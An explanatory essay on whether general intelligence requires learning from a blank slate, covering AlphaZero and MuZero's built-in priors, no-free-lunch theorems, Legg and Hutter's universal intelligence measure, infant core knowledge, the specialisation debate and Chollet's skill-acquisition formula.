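# Does general intelligence require learning from a blank slate? The arguments and the tests

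## What the dispute is about

General intelligence is the ability to handle many different kinds of task. Researchers in psychology and artificial intelligence (AI) have never agreed on what that ability consists of. Language models, programs that learn to produce text by training on very large amounts of it, have sharpened the disagreement because they can do a great deal and acquired their abilities in a way no person has.

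Such a model already writes in about a hundred languages and can explain the grammar of most of them. A newborn child speaks none, but it will learn whichever one it grows up with, Finnish as readily as Yoruba. The question is which of the two is more general.

People who answer "the model" judge each by what it can do today. *A Definition of AGI* (2025) proposes scoring AI systems from 0% to 100%, with the mark for artificial general intelligence (AGI) set at the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A newborn would score close to zero on that scale. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, a comment in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that, by reasonable standards, generally intelligent artificial systems already exist (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*).

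People who answer "the child" consider what each could come to do and how much help it would need. Teachers often judge this way. *On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) points out that the children considered gifted are more often those who learn fast than those who know many facts. *Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, an If Anyone Builds It page that accompanies a book on the dangers of AI, similarly recommends judging machines by how much they learn rather than how much they know. In *Rumors of AGI’s arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus object on related grounds to claims like that of Chen and colleagues. They argue that high scores on benchmarks (fixed sets of test tasks) are different from flexibility in the real world, and that AGI has historically meant the latter.

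Until recently, nobody had to choose between defining general intelligence by what a system can do and by how it learns, because adults who can do many things got there by learning them. Humans are also the only known case of general intelligence, and *What General Intelligence Requires* (2026) concludes that a theory has to separate what any general intelligence would need from what humans merely happen to exhibit. A language model acquires broad abilities only after training on more text than a person could read in a lifetime, so broad ability no longer implies learning as a person does.

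One response is to score capability and efficiency separately. *Intelligence as Useful Structure* (2026) does this because a system can be capable but inefficient, or efficient but narrow. It measures capability as the probability that a system reaches its goal, averaged over a chosen collection of environments. The model then scores higher on capability, and the child very probably scores higher on efficiency. The capability scores depend heavily on the environments, which the user of the measure has to choose. A newborn scores zero if the environments are written examinations, but would score quite differently if they were the households in which a child might grow up and capability were measured ten years later.

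### The basic terms

A *learner* is any system whose behaviour improves with experience, such as a child, a crow or a neural network. *Experience* is what the learner takes in, such as the sentences a child hears or the games a chess program plays. A *prior*, or inductive bias, is anything a learner brings to a task that makes it favour some conclusions over others. For example, many image-recognition networks are built to treat a shape the same way wherever it appears in the picture.

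*Skill* is how well a system does a task now, and a chess rating measures it. *Skill acquisition* is how the system comes to do the task, which for a chess player means years of lessons, games and analysis. AlphaZero, a DeepMind program, shows that a general method of acquiring skill can produce specialized systems. In *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, Silver, Hubert and colleagues (2017) used a single method to reach superhuman skill at chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi, but they trained a separate network for each game. *Learning to Play* (2026) notes that a network that has learned chess cannot play Go well.

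*Sample efficiency* is how little experience a learner needs to reach a given level of skill. AlphaZero played 44 million games against itself during its nine hours of chess training. A person who played ten games a day for sixty years would finish about 219,000, or one two-hundredth as many.

*Pretraining* is the first, long stage of a language model's training, usually on a large body of human text and images. The model predicts the next word of a passage, and the training procedure adjusts the model's parameters, the stored numbers that determine its behaviour, to improve later predictions. *In-context learning* is adaptation to examples or observations in the model's working input, without changing the parameters. For example, a user might paste in the word list and grammar of an invented language and ask the model to translate a sentence into it.

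*Continual learning* means continuing to learn after deployment without forgetting what was learned earlier. In *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, Silver and Sutton (2025) imagine a health assistant that tracks a user's sleep and diet for many months and adjusts its advice accordingly. They contrast this with the usual practice for language models, in which little or nothing carries over from one conversation to the next. Their account of learning by trial and error covers both changes to a network's parameters and adaptation in context, so it does not depend on a particular mechanism.

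### Three meanings of "from scratch"

A learner that starts "from scratch" may have no experience of the task, no knowledge of the domain to which the task belongs, or no priors of any kind. The term *blank slate* strictly means a learner without priors, but it is also used loosely for one that is only new to the task or the domain. Each meaning calls for a different test. Chess illustrates this well because researchers have built chess learners that are blank to different degrees.

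Suppose that "from scratch" means without experience of the task. The test is then to tell the learner the rules, show it no games, and measure its strength after a set amount of play. An adult who has just read the rulebook can sit this test, and may draw on everything he or she knows about other games. AlphaZero sat it too. Silver and colleagues described its learning as *tabula rasa*, Latin for a blank slate, by which they meant that the network began with random parameters and saw no human games. They were open about what they did supply:

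- a network whose inputs and outputs match the grid of the board;
- perfect knowledge of the rules, for simulating moves ahead and scoring finished games;
- an encoding of special rules such as castling and draws by repetition;
- the typical number of legal moves, which set the amount of random exploration;
- a limit on the length of a game.

On those terms AlphaZero overtook Stockfish, the reigning computer champion of 2016, after four hours of training.

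If "from scratch" means without knowledge of the domain, the learner can't be given the rules either, and must find out from play how a knight moves and what ends a game. *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model* (Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues, 2019) introduced MuZero, a successor to AlphaZero built for this harder condition. MuZero looks ahead using a learned model of the game instead of the perfect simulator AlphaZero used, and it matched AlphaZero's superhuman play. MuZero was still given some knowledge of chess. The environment supplies the legal moves for the current board position, so the network has to do without that list only in the positions it simulates further ahead. The researchers also gave the chess network the last 100 board positions as input, where AlphaZero had used eight, so that it could predict draws correctly, a choice that required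 knowing the drawing rules.

A learner that isn't given the rules of a domain may still know something about it. *Learning the Latent Rules of a Game from Data* (2024) describes an experiment in which a small pretrained language model was trained further on nothing but written chess moves, to test whether it would learn the rules. The model's pretraining text may well have included chess books and commentary, so unless somebody has checked, the result could reflect knowledge the model already had.

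The remaining meaning, no priors of any kind, is far more demanding. Marcus (2018), in *Innateness, AlphaZero, and Artificial Intelligence*, writes cognition as a function of four variables:

cognition = f(a, r, k, e)

Here *a* stands for innate algorithms, *r* for innate formats for representing things, *k* for innate knowledge and *e* for experience. A true blank slate would set *r* and *k* to zero, reduce *a* to a minimum, such as a rule for adjusting connections after a reward, and leave the rest to *e*. Marcus argued that AlphaZero is not a blank slate by this standard. Its programmers built in the game rules, a procedure for searching through moves and replies, and convolutional layers, which treat a pattern the same way wherever it appears on the board. The later MuZero does without the rules but keeps the search and the convolutional layers. A strict chess test would also have to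 remove the search, the convolutional layers and the board-shaped input, and no learner could pass it, because learning without any priors is impossible.

A newborn starts from scratch at language in that it knows no vocabulary or grammar of Finnish or Yoruba, but it certainly has priors. Whether a language model starts from scratch depends on whether its learning is measured from before or after pretraining. Its parameters are random at first, and it needs trillions of words to become competent, but once pretrained it may pick up the basics of an unfamiliar language from a few pages of notes. Two people can therefore call the same model hopelessly slow and remarkably quick to learn because they are measuring from different points.

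### What generality is, and what would be evidence of it

What general intelligence is and what counts as good evidence of it are separate questions. The height of a mercury column, for example, is excellent evidence of temperature, but temperature is not a height. People arguing about AI often confuse the two questions, usually by taking a system's test result to settle what intelligence is.

Chollet (2019) observes in *On the Measure of Intelligence* that no one is born knowing chess, so a person who plays it well must have used a general ability to learn. Strong play is therefore good evidence of intelligence in a human being. The same inference fails for a program, whose strength may come from its programmers' knowledge or from practically unlimited training data. Chollet concludes that intelligence lies in the process of acquiring skills, but his point about evidence does not depend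 on that conclusion. Someone who thinks generality is simply a wide range of abilities can agree that a high chess rating is a poor guide to what else a program can do.

A learning test can also be the best evidence available even if learning is not the essence of general intelligence. If Anyone Builds It describes two people, Alice and Beth, who have just moved to a new town. Alice memorises her routes to the hardware store, the grocery store and the office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may well be faster on the usual errands, and a test limited to those errands would rank her first. But if both are sent to an unfamiliar address without directions, Alice will struggle, while Beth can use an ability she already had, without learning anything new on the trip. An examiner who cares only about abilities therefore has good reason to set tasks that are new to the candidate, particularly when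 the candidate may have met the familiar ones in training.

A score, whether on familiar tasks or new ones, does not identify the process that produced it. IEEE's overview *Artificial general intelligence* reports the argument that passing a benchmark cannot show how a system solved the problem. *Representation in large language models* (2025) similarly concludes that behaviour alone cannot settle with certainty whether a model relies on an internal representation of its subject or on something closer to a look-up table. It recommends probing the network for states that carry the relevant information, then altering those states to see whether the behaviour changes. The method may be of secondary interest if generality depends only on what a system can do, but if it depends on how the system came to do it, a score means little without a record of the training.

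Tests of learning also have weaknesses. Chollet built a benchmark of abstract puzzles to measure how efficiently a system acquires skill, but *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that it may instead measure aptitude for that class of puzzle. That would be a flaw in the benchmark, and the definition of intelligence behind it could still be right.

### The four views

On the acquisition view, generality is efficiency in acquiring new skills, whatever the learner already knows. Chollet's definition is its standard statement.

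Under the raw-experience view, a general learner must also be able to build its knowledge, including language, from experience in an environment. On this view, a system that starts with a large collection of human writing has not shown that it can do so.

According to the outcome view, generality is the breadth and level of a system's abilities, however the system gained them. The ability to learn new things counts as one of those abilities.

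On the specialisation view, every learner is specialised, including humans, so none is general and learners can be compared only by how adaptable they are. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) would rank systems by how quickly they learn a new task and how wide a range of tasks they can learn.

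## Why no learner starts entirely blank, and whether any is general

John Locke gave the blank slate its best-known modern form. In *An Essay Concerning Human Understanding* (1690), he asked readers to suppose that the mind starts as white paper, without any ideas, and argued that all its ideas come from experience. Gottfried Wilhelm Leibniz answered him in the *New Essays on Human Understanding*, written around 1704 but not published until 1765. Leibniz compared the mind to a block of marble with veins in it. A sculptor can cut any figure from a uniform block, but if the veins already trace the outline of Hercules, then Hercules is in some sense in the stone, though someone must still work to uncover him.

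Locke and Leibniz were closer than their metaphors suggest. Locke denied that people have innate ideas, but he assumed that the mind can perceive, remember, compare and combine, which are abilities that blank paper lacks. Leibniz accepted the old maxim that nothing is in the intellect that was not first in the senses, but made an exception for the intellect itself. In Marcus's formula, Locke's position sets innate knowledge to zero but keeps some innate algorithms. Neither philosopher could say how much a mind must start with, but computer scientists later proved that it must start with something.

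### Why a learner without priors cannot generalise

Tom Mitchell argued in *The Need for Biases in Learning Generalizations* (1980) that a learner without a bias, or prior, has to keep every rule that fits its examples. For any new case, half of those rules give yes and half give no, so the learner can classify only the examples it has already seen.

David Wolpert (1996) proved a broader result, one of several "no-free-lunch" theorems, in *The Lack of A Priori Distinctions Between Learning Algorithms*. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) state it for yes-or-no problems in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*: averaged over all possible problems, every learner gets 50% of the unseen examples right.

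A small example shows why. Suppose that a hidden rule labels each of the eight three-digit binary strings, from 000 to 111, with 0 or 1. A learner sees that 000, 001 and 010 have the label 0 and that 100, 101 and 110 have the label 1, and must guess the labels of 011 and 111. Four rules fit these six examples, one for each way of labelling the two remaining strings. Most people would notice that the label matches the first digit, and would guess 0 and 1. The table shows the number of correct guesses made by a learner that copies the first digit and by a contrarian that guesses the opposite.

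| True labels of 011 and 111 | Copies the first digit (guesses 0, 1) | Contrarian (guesses 1, 0) |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 0, 1 | 2 | 0 |
| 1, 0 | 0 | 2 |
| 1, 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Average | 1 | 1 |

Both learners get one of the two strings right on average, as would a learner that tossed a coin. The same count applies to each of the 64 ways the six visible labels could have come out, so the average holds over all 256 possible rules. Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland (2026) give the general form in *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction*. With *n* inputs, *k* possible labels and *m* examples, *k*^(*n*−*m*) rules fit the examples, and each possible label for an unseen input appears in exactly 1/*k* of them.

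Averaging in this way treats every rule as equally likely. *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011) illustrates how strange that assumption is. Under it, a green sky tomorrow would be as likely as a blue one, even after a thousand years of blue skies.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that a learner that starts blank can't avoid the difficulty by picking up its priors from earlier problems, or by having evolution do so on its behalf. Deciding what kind of problem to expect next, given the problems so far, is itself a learning problem, and the same counting argument applies to it.

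In a thought experiment about evolution, each creature in an infinite population is born with a fixed rule for responding to inputs. One input arrives each day, and only the creatures that respond correctly survive. After three days, every survivor has responded correctly to three inputs. If the original population contained all possible rules in equal numbers, the survivors do no better than chance on the fourth day. Selection produces creatures that can cope with new inputs only if suitable rules were more common from the start. In nature they probably were, because molecules that combine at random form simple mechanisms more often than complicated ones.

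### Defining generality with a minimal prior

Since every learner needs a prior, a definition of general intelligence might ask for one so weak that it rules nothing out. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, took this approach. They began with an informal definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, and turned it into a formula:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ), summed over every environment μ in E

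The terms are as follows:

- π is the agent, which can be anything that receives observations and rewards and chooses actions.
- μ is an environment, which answers each action with a new observation and a reward. A game of chess is one example.
- E is the set of all environments that a computer program could simulate and whose rewards add up to no more than 1.
- V(π, μ) is the total reward that the agent can expect in that environment.
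- K(μ) is the environment's complexity, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

An environment's weight halves with every extra bit in the program it needs, so an environment whose program is ten bits longer counts about a thousandth as much. No environment in the set has a weight of zero. The weights express Occam's razor, the preference for the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Legg and Hutter point out that intelligence tests already reward this preference. A candidate asked to continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 should answer 10, although a fourth-degree polynomial also fits these numbers and gives 58.

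On this measure, IBM's chess computer Deep Blue has a very low score. It ranks below a simple program that records which actions have brought reward after each observation, because Deep Blue cannot use even a trivial pattern outside chess. AIXI, a theoretical agent, has the highest score. It considers every computable environment, weights each by its simplicity and its fit with experience, and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. No computer can run AIXI or calculate an agent's exact score, because no program can compute K for every environment. Legg and Hutter were unsure how well people would do. They described the human brain as "quite specialised", since much of it processes information from the human senses, and thought that some learning algorithms might approach or exceed a person's score.

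A weakness of the measure is that K, the length of the shortest program, depends on the "reference machine" that runs the program. Changing the machine alters the complexity of any environment by at most a fixed number of bits, the length of a translator between the two machines. Legg and Hutter acknowledged that this could still change the ranking of agents, but they expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents as long as the machine was simple.

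Leike and Hutter (2015), in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, showed how much the choice of reference machine can change an agent's score. Once AIXI's first action is known, one can construct an environment where that action leads to zero reward forever and any other leads to full reward forever. If the reference machine gives this environment nearly all the weight, AIXI scores close to 0, while an agent that starts with a different action scores close to 1. Similarly, for any computable strategy, even doing nothing, some choice of machine puts it near the top of the ranking. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is entirely subjective.

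A bad prior can also stop a learner from learning. Leike and Hutter describe a version of AIXI whose prior makes it almost certain that leaving a given routine will bring zero reward forever. The agent keeps to the routine as long as it yields moderate reward, so it never finds out that the prior is wrong. When predicting binary digits, such an agent can keep being right only a third of the time, which is worse than guessing by coin toss.

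These priors are contrived, and Leike and Hutter themselves call the machines behind them unnatural. But excluding unnatural machines requires defining a natural one, and they knew of no successful attempt to do so. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) supports measuring performance across many environments but rejects using Occam's razor to weight them.

Ebtekar and colleagues, again including Hutter, now count a program as short if it is short for a learner that can consult all the information already available to it, instead of seeking an absolute standard of simplicity. For example, a program that writes out *Hamlet* from nothing must be long, but one that downloads the text can be very short. The researchers prove that, apart from a fixed constant, a rival can out-predict their ideal learner only to the extent that the rival's code already contains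 additional information about the data. The result covers prediction but not action, and no computer could run the ideal learner. Because simplicity in this theory depends on what the learner already has, the theory doesn't supply a neutral starting point for ranking all agents.

### What people start with

The developmental psychologist Elizabeth Spelke calls the cognitive systems humans start with *core knowledge*. In *Core Knowledge*, Spelke and Kinzler (2007) describe separate systems for objects, agents, number and space. Infants expect an object to hold together as it moves, to follow a continuous path, and to affect other objects only by touching them. They expect agents, unlike objects, to pursue goals.

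Experimenters usually infer these expectations from how long infants look, because infants tend to look longer at something surprising. In Karen Wynn's *Addition and Subtraction by Human Infants* (1992), five-month-olds saw a doll on a small stage. A screen then hid the doll, and a hand placed a second one behind the screen. When the screen dropped, the infants looked longer if they saw one doll than if they saw two. Infants can learn a lot in five months, though, so the result does not establish that the expectation is innate.

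Animals provide a cleaner test because experimenters can control everything a newly hatched chick sees. In *Perception of Partly Occluded Objects by Young Chicks*, Regolin and Vallortigara (1995) raised each chick alone with a cardboard triangle. The chicks later preferred a partly covered triangle to one in separate pieces, so they apparently treated the partly hidden triangle as whole. This makes it plausible that human infants also begin with some expectations about objects, although experiments on chicks cannot establish which ones. Whether people also have innate knowledge of language is a separate dispute. Chollet's test of machine intelligence allows all candidates to start with the same core knowledge.

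*A Critique of Pure Learning and What Artificial Neural Networks Can Learn from Animal Brains* (Anthony Zador, 2019) estimates the limit on how much a newborn can inherit. The human genome has about three billion letters, each able to carry two bits, so it can hold about six billion bits. A human brain has about 10^11 neurons and 10^14 connections. Specifying the target of one connection takes about 37 bits, so a complete wiring diagram would take 3.7 × 10^15 bits, some 600,000 times as many as the genome can hold. The genome must therefore encode general rules for growing a brain.

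Zador argues that most animal behaviour is innate, citing colts that walk within hours of birth and spiders that hunt without practice. A short set of rules can carry a strong prior. Goldblum and colleagues note that a programmer can specify the untrained form of a nearly state-of-the-art image-recognition network in 280 characters of code.

By adulthood, people have learned a great deal beyond what they inherited. In *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games*, Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured how much people depend on this knowledge in a new task. They built a simple game in which the player climbs ladders and avoids hazards to reach a goal, and gave no instructions. They then changed how the game looked but not its underlying structure. Some versions replaced the ladders and hazards with plain blocks of colour. Others hid which parts of the screen were objects, or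 made things that behaved alike look different.

People finished the original game in about two minutes. When the researchers removed some of the most basic cues, the average rose to more than twenty minutes. Knowing that the world consists of objects, and that similar-looking things behave similarly, helped players more than recognising a ladder. An artificial agent that learned by trial and error was far slower than people on the original game, but it took about as long whether or not the game used familiar pictures, because it had no prior knowledge of what they showed. The players were adults, so the experiment cannot separate what they were born with from what they had learned. It shows that quick learning in a new game can depend mostly on knowledge players already have.

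### The case that no intelligence is general

If human learning depends this heavily on particular expectations, it may look general only to other humans. Goldfeder and three coauthors, including Yann LeCun, a Turing Award winner and Meta's former chief AI scientist, argue for this conclusion. They contend that people are good at the tasks that mattered for survival and cannot see how much lies outside that range. They conclude that Magnus Carlsen, who may be the best human chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, because programs that are not especially hard to write play far better.

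They also argue from the number of possible tasks. A learner needs one bit for each possible input to store an arbitrary yes-or-no rule, so a rule for inputs of sixty binary digits takes about 10^18 bits. That is more than ten thousand bits for every connection in a human brain, and a single glance at a room provides far more input than sixty digits. Any brain or computer can therefore represent only a tiny fraction of the possible rules.

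Goldfeder and colleagues' remaining argument concerns limited resources. An organism that adapts to one niche often does worse in others. Similarly, a neural network trained on several tasks at once can do worse on each if the tasks pull its parameters in different directions, an effect called negative transfer. AlphaFold, DeepMind's program for predicting protein shapes, made its major advance by concentrating on that one problem. They doubt that a system built to both predict protein shapes and fold laundry would match a specialist at either task.

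Alison Gopnik, a psychologist at the University of California, Berkeley, reaches a similar position from studying children. "There's no such thing as general intelligence, artificial or natural," she told Scientific American for *In the Race to Artificial General Intelligence, Where’s the Finish Line?*. She argues that different problems need different abilities, some of which conflict. Young children learn quickly and flexibly, but their rapidly changing minds make them poor long-term planners. This trade-off limits what a person can do well at one age, but it is weaker evidence about a whole life, since the same person can learn flexibly as a child and plan well as an adult.

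Goldfeder and colleagues propose replacing general intelligence with "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence" as the aim of AI research. A system would have this intelligence if it could learn to outperform humans at any task they can do, and could also learn useful tasks they cannot do.

Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, objected in December 2025 after LeCun said on a podcast that the generality of human intelligence is an illusion. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* quotes his reply that LeCun was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". Hassabis accepted that any finite system must specialise to some degree in the kinds of problem it learns from. He called a system general if its architecture could in theory learn anything computable, given enough time, memory and data. He believes human brains and large AI models both come close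 to this. He found it more remarkable that people evolved for hunting and gathering could invent chess than that they play it imperfectly.

Goldfeder and colleagues answer that nobody has unlimited time or memory, and that under real constraints people can handle only a small fraction of the possible problems. They have a good case against Hassabis's standard, which is too easy to meet. With unlimited memory and data, a program that only recorded the right answer for each input could learn any rule that has a finite number of possible inputs, and few people would call that program intelligent. Another problem with the standard is that an agent that has to act to gather data may never gather the data it needs, however long it has, as Leike and Hutter's timid version of AIXI shows.

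### Whether no-free-lunch supports the specialisation view

Goldfeder and colleagues use the no-free-lunch theorem to argue that true generality is impossible. The theorem does rule out a learner that beats chance on average across all possible problems, weighted equally. But almost all of those problems are patternless, and no learner could do well on them. Goldblum and colleagues quantify how rare patterns are: at most one in 512 binary strings of a given length has a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Failing to learn a patternless rule is hardly a sign of narrowness, because there is nothing to learn beyond a list of its cases.

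Real-world data are very different. Goldblum and colleagues compressed the labels of a range of real datasets far below the length that random labels would need. They also trained an image-recognition network on tables of data, including records of airline delays and clicks on advertisements, entering each column as a pixel. The network still predicted well, although it was built to exploit relationships between neighbouring pixels, which are meaningless in a table. They think this is because the network also has a much broader preference for simple rules. They found the same preference in untrained language models, which produced simple sequences far more often than complex ones even though their parameters were random.

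These experiments are good evidence that one prior can work in many unrelated domains. They do not show that a single trained network can master them all, because the researchers trained a separate network on each dataset, much as DeepMind trained AlphaZero separately on each game.

Ebtekar and colleagues raise a deeper objection to this reply. Goldblum and colleagues infer that future data will be simple because real data have been simple so far, and the theorem shows that experience alone cannot justify this kind of inference. The objection is sound, but it applies equally to narrow learners. A program that only predicts how proteins fold also has to assume that future proteins will behave like past ones. The problem of justifying induction therefore gives no reason to prefer narrow learners to broad ones.

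The theorem does imply the more modest conclusion argued for in *The Relativity of AGI* (2026), that no notion of general learning is independent of the distribution of tasks. Calling a system general presupposes some range of tasks, even if unstated, so people who call humans or language models general should specify the range they have in mind. Within a stated range, one learner can still be more general than another, and Goldfeder and colleagues themselves want to compare systems by how many tasks they can learn.

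Goldfeder and colleagues' best argument is the one from limited resources, which does not need the theorem. A specialist will often beat a generalist of the same size at the specialist's own task. But a system can be general without being the best at everything, just as a family doctor has broader competence than a heart surgeon but can't replace one. Goldfeder and colleagues also count it as specialisation that some large models send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters. But this specialisation is inside the model, which as a whole still handles all of the queries. The same may be true of a brain with separate regions for sight and speech.

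Experiments are therefore needed to determine how broad a finite learner can be and how much it must give up for that breadth. Goldfeder and colleagues are close to Chollet on what to measure, and describe their definition as most similar to his. They differ mainly in refusing to call such an ability general and in rejecting human performance as the benchmark for progress.

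## The view that generality is efficiency in acquiring new skills

Chollet agrees with Goldfeder and colleagues that human intelligence is specialised. For example, people are very good at finding the shortest route through a small number of points, but they are worse than one of the simplest algorithms at finding the longest route. Chollet still speaks of general intelligence, but as a matter of degree. A system has more of it if it can learn a wider range of tasks, or learn them with less knowledge and practice.

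### Why skill is not enough

His argument has three steps:

1. Developers can give a system any level of skill at a task they know in advance, by building in knowledge or supplying training data, without making it better at anything else.
2. A machine's skill at a known task is therefore poor evidence of intelligence.
3. Intelligence is better understood as the rate at which a system turns its knowledge and experience into new skills, on tasks that its past experience does not already settle.

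To show that built-in knowledge can produce skill, Chollet imagines an engineer who works out how to solve one kind of IQ-test question and writes the method as a program. The program answers every question of that kind and can do nothing else. Any intelligence involved belongs to the engineer, who could have done the same for many other problems.

A program can also gain skill from training data. It could store every game situation it meets along with the right move, and in a new situation copy the move from the most similar one in its memory. Given unlimited data, such a program could master any video game, but storing more would never make it better at generalizing from old situations to new ones. Chollet gives the real example of OpenAI Five, which beat top players of the video game Dota 2 after the equivalent of 45,000 years of play. When OpenAI opened it to the public, players who were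 not champions found reliable ways to beat it within days. It could also handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters.

The first two steps are hard to dispute. The third is more of a choice, because someone could accept that skill at known tasks is poor evidence and test skill at unknown tasks instead, leaving learning out of the definition. Chollet does not claim to rule this out. He offers his definition as a useful target for research and accepts that others may be valid for other purposes. ARC Prize, the organisation that runs his benchmark, takes a firmer position. Its *ARC-AGI Series* defines AGI as a system that can match human learning efficiency. It rejects the popular alternative, a system that can automate most economically valuable work, as an incorrect measure of intelligence.

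### The formula

Chollet distinguishes an "intelligent system" from the "skill program" it writes while practising a task during a training phase. The skill program then has to handle new situations from the same task on its own. When a neural network is trained to play one game, the finished network is the skill program and the training procedure is the intelligent system, so the network has the skill but only the procedure can have intelligence.

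The intelligence of a system over a chosen scope of tasks is:

I = average over every task T in the scope of [ ω × θ × Σ p(C) × GD / (P + E) ]

The sum runs over every curriculum C that brings the system to the required skill. The terms are as follows:

- The *scope* is the set of tasks under consideration. A score has no meaning without one.
- θ is the level of skill that counts as solving the task, and ω is the value that whoever is measuring places on solving it. For human-like intelligence, ω would be zero for tasks that have no bearing on human life.
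- A *curriculum*, C, is everything that passes between the task and the system in one training run: the situations, the responses and the feedback. Its probability is p(C). If some training runs end in failure, the probabilities in the sum add up to less than 1 and the score falls. Better teaching can raise it.
- GD is the *generalization difficulty*, the share of the solution still missing after one combines everything in the untrained system with the simplest program that performs perfectly in training.
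- P stands for *priors*, the share of the solution's information that the system has before training.
- E stands for *experience*, the relevant information that is new to the system at each step of training, added up and expressed on the same scale as P. Repeating something the system has already learned adds nothing, but information that it fails to absorb counts again the next time it appears.

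Chollet measures information by the length of the shortest program that produces it, as Legg and Hutter did for the complexity of an environment. The "solution" in these definitions is the shortest skill program that reaches the skill threshold θ.

Generalization difficulty is the least familiar of these quantities. Suppose a learner is trained on two numbers, −0.75 labelled "no" and 0.15 labelled "yes". One of the simplest rules that fit is to answer "yes" to anything above zero. This rule fails if the test includes −0.1 and the right answer is "yes". A longer program that stores both examples and copies the label of the nearest one gets it right. If the simplest rule that fits the training examples also works in the test, generalization difficulty is zero, and so is the score for that task. Chollet reasons that such a task contains nothing new to adapt to.

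### A worked example

Suppose the scope is a single task, ω × θ equals 1, and each system always reaches the required skill. The shortest solution is 1,000 bits long. System B has twice the priors and twice the experience of system A. System C starts with most of the solution.

| | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relevant information before training | 200 bits | 400 bits | 800 bits |
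| New relevant information in training | 800 bits | 1,600 bits | 200 bits |
| P + E | 0.2 + 0.8 = 1.0 | 0.4 + 1.6 = 2.0 | 0.8 + 0.2 = 1.0 |
| Generalization difficulty | 0.5 | 0.5 | at most 0.2 |
| Score | 0.5 | 0.25 | at most 0.2 |

All three end up equally skilled, but A's score is twice B's. System B lacked only 600 bits when training began, but its experience comes to 1,600 bits because it absorbed so little at each step that it had to receive much of the information several times. If A had reached the required skill in only half of its training runs, its score would have dropped to 0.25, the same as B's.

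The comparison between A and B is simplified by holding generalization difficulty (GD) fixed. Extra priors usually lower GD, because it depends partly on what the system starts with. The table assumes that B's extra priors only duplicate what the simplest training solution would provide anyway. That assumption cannot hold for C, which lacks only 200 bits of the solution at the start, so its GD cannot exceed 0.2. Relevant priors can therefore lower a score in two ways, by increasing P and by reducing GD, and a system that starts with the complete solution scores zero.

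Chollet's definition does not require a blank slate. He attributes people's ability to learn efficiently to their priors, and recommends building core knowledge into AI systems. He asks only that comparisons between systems account for their priors. But he exempts priors about how to learn, such as an expectation that the world has a modular structure, because he considers them part of intelligence itself.

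The formula also subtracts little for knowledge that has no bearing on the task. A system with complete knowledge of Roman history would score about the same on a chess puzzle as one without it. A language model trained on much of the internet can therefore score well, provided that its training data did not contain most of the solution.

### Whether anyone can measure it

For a pretrained model, though, nobody knows how much of a given solution was in its training data. Chollet calls it "generally impractical" to quantify prior knowledge fully. The problem is worse for language models because the score depends on whether measurement starts before or after pretraining. Suppose a network had to see a fact fifty times to learn it. The fact may count towards experience up to fifty times if measurement starts before pretraining, but it counts only once, as a prior, if measurement starts afterwards.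 Starting later also reduces generalization difficulty, since the initial system already contains more of the solution, so the score could rise or fall.

Chollet proposes comparing only systems with similar priors, so that the priors themselves don't have to be measured. The examiner fixes a scope and a level of skill that all the candidates can reach, then measures how much experience each one needs to reach it. This works well for two language models with the same pretraining, but not for a language model and a child, unless the tasks are so unusual that the model's training text gives it no advantage. Chollet wrote in 2019 that systems with more extensive priors than a test assumes should not take that test. ARC Prize nevertheless uses his puzzles to track the most advanced AI models, arguing that the puzzles require only core knowledge and no language.

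Another objection is that nobody can compute the formula, for the same reason that nobody can compute Legg and Hutter's measure. Any working solution gives an upper limit on the length of the shortest one. But the formula uses differences and ratios between such lengths, so upper limits on the lengths don't give a limit on the result. The choice of reference machine also matters here, since a shift of a few hundred bits would greatly change the scores in the worked example.

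Chollet replies that developers could aim for a "computable approximation" of the formula, but he has not specified one that would settle a close comparison between two very different systems. The objection defeats any claim that a particular model has a Chollet score of, say, 0.4. It matters less when the formula is used as a guide to designing tests, because an examiner can use tasks that the developers have not seen, limit the number of examples and list the priors that the tasks assume without computing the formula.

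The formula also leaves out some kinds of efficiency that people usually care about. A system that learns from three examples gets the same score whether it takes a second or a month. Chollet lists efficiency in computation, time, energy and risk as possible additions, but considers information efficiency the most useful for guiding research.

### Adaptation, and the expert who has stopped learning

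Pei Wang, a computer scientist at Temple University, takes a related view in *On Defining Artificial Intelligence* (2019). He defines intelligence as the capacity to adapt to an environment while working with insufficient knowledge and resources, and he contrasts it with computation. A conventional program follows a fixed procedure that turns each input into the correct output. For many problems, people have no such procedure, or no time to carry it out, so they do the best they can.

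Wang defines insufficiency by three conditions. The system must be finite, with limited speed and memory. It must work in real time, so that new tasks can arrive at any moment and a late answer loses value. And it must be open, with no restriction on the content of the tasks it may face. A doctor in an emergency department works under all three conditions. Wang accepts that some tasks will be easy and familiar, but he thinks those tasks do not demand intelligence.

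Wang defines adaptation as the attempt to use past experience to meet new demands, whether or not the attempt succeeds. If the world changes unpredictably, a sensible adjustment can make matters worse and still be adaptive. Adaptation must also happen within the lifetime of a single system, so evolution does not count. Wang considers the opposite of intelligence to be "having a constant and invariant ability", like an animal's instinct or a pocket calculator's arithmetic. He grants that instinct often works better in a stable environment.

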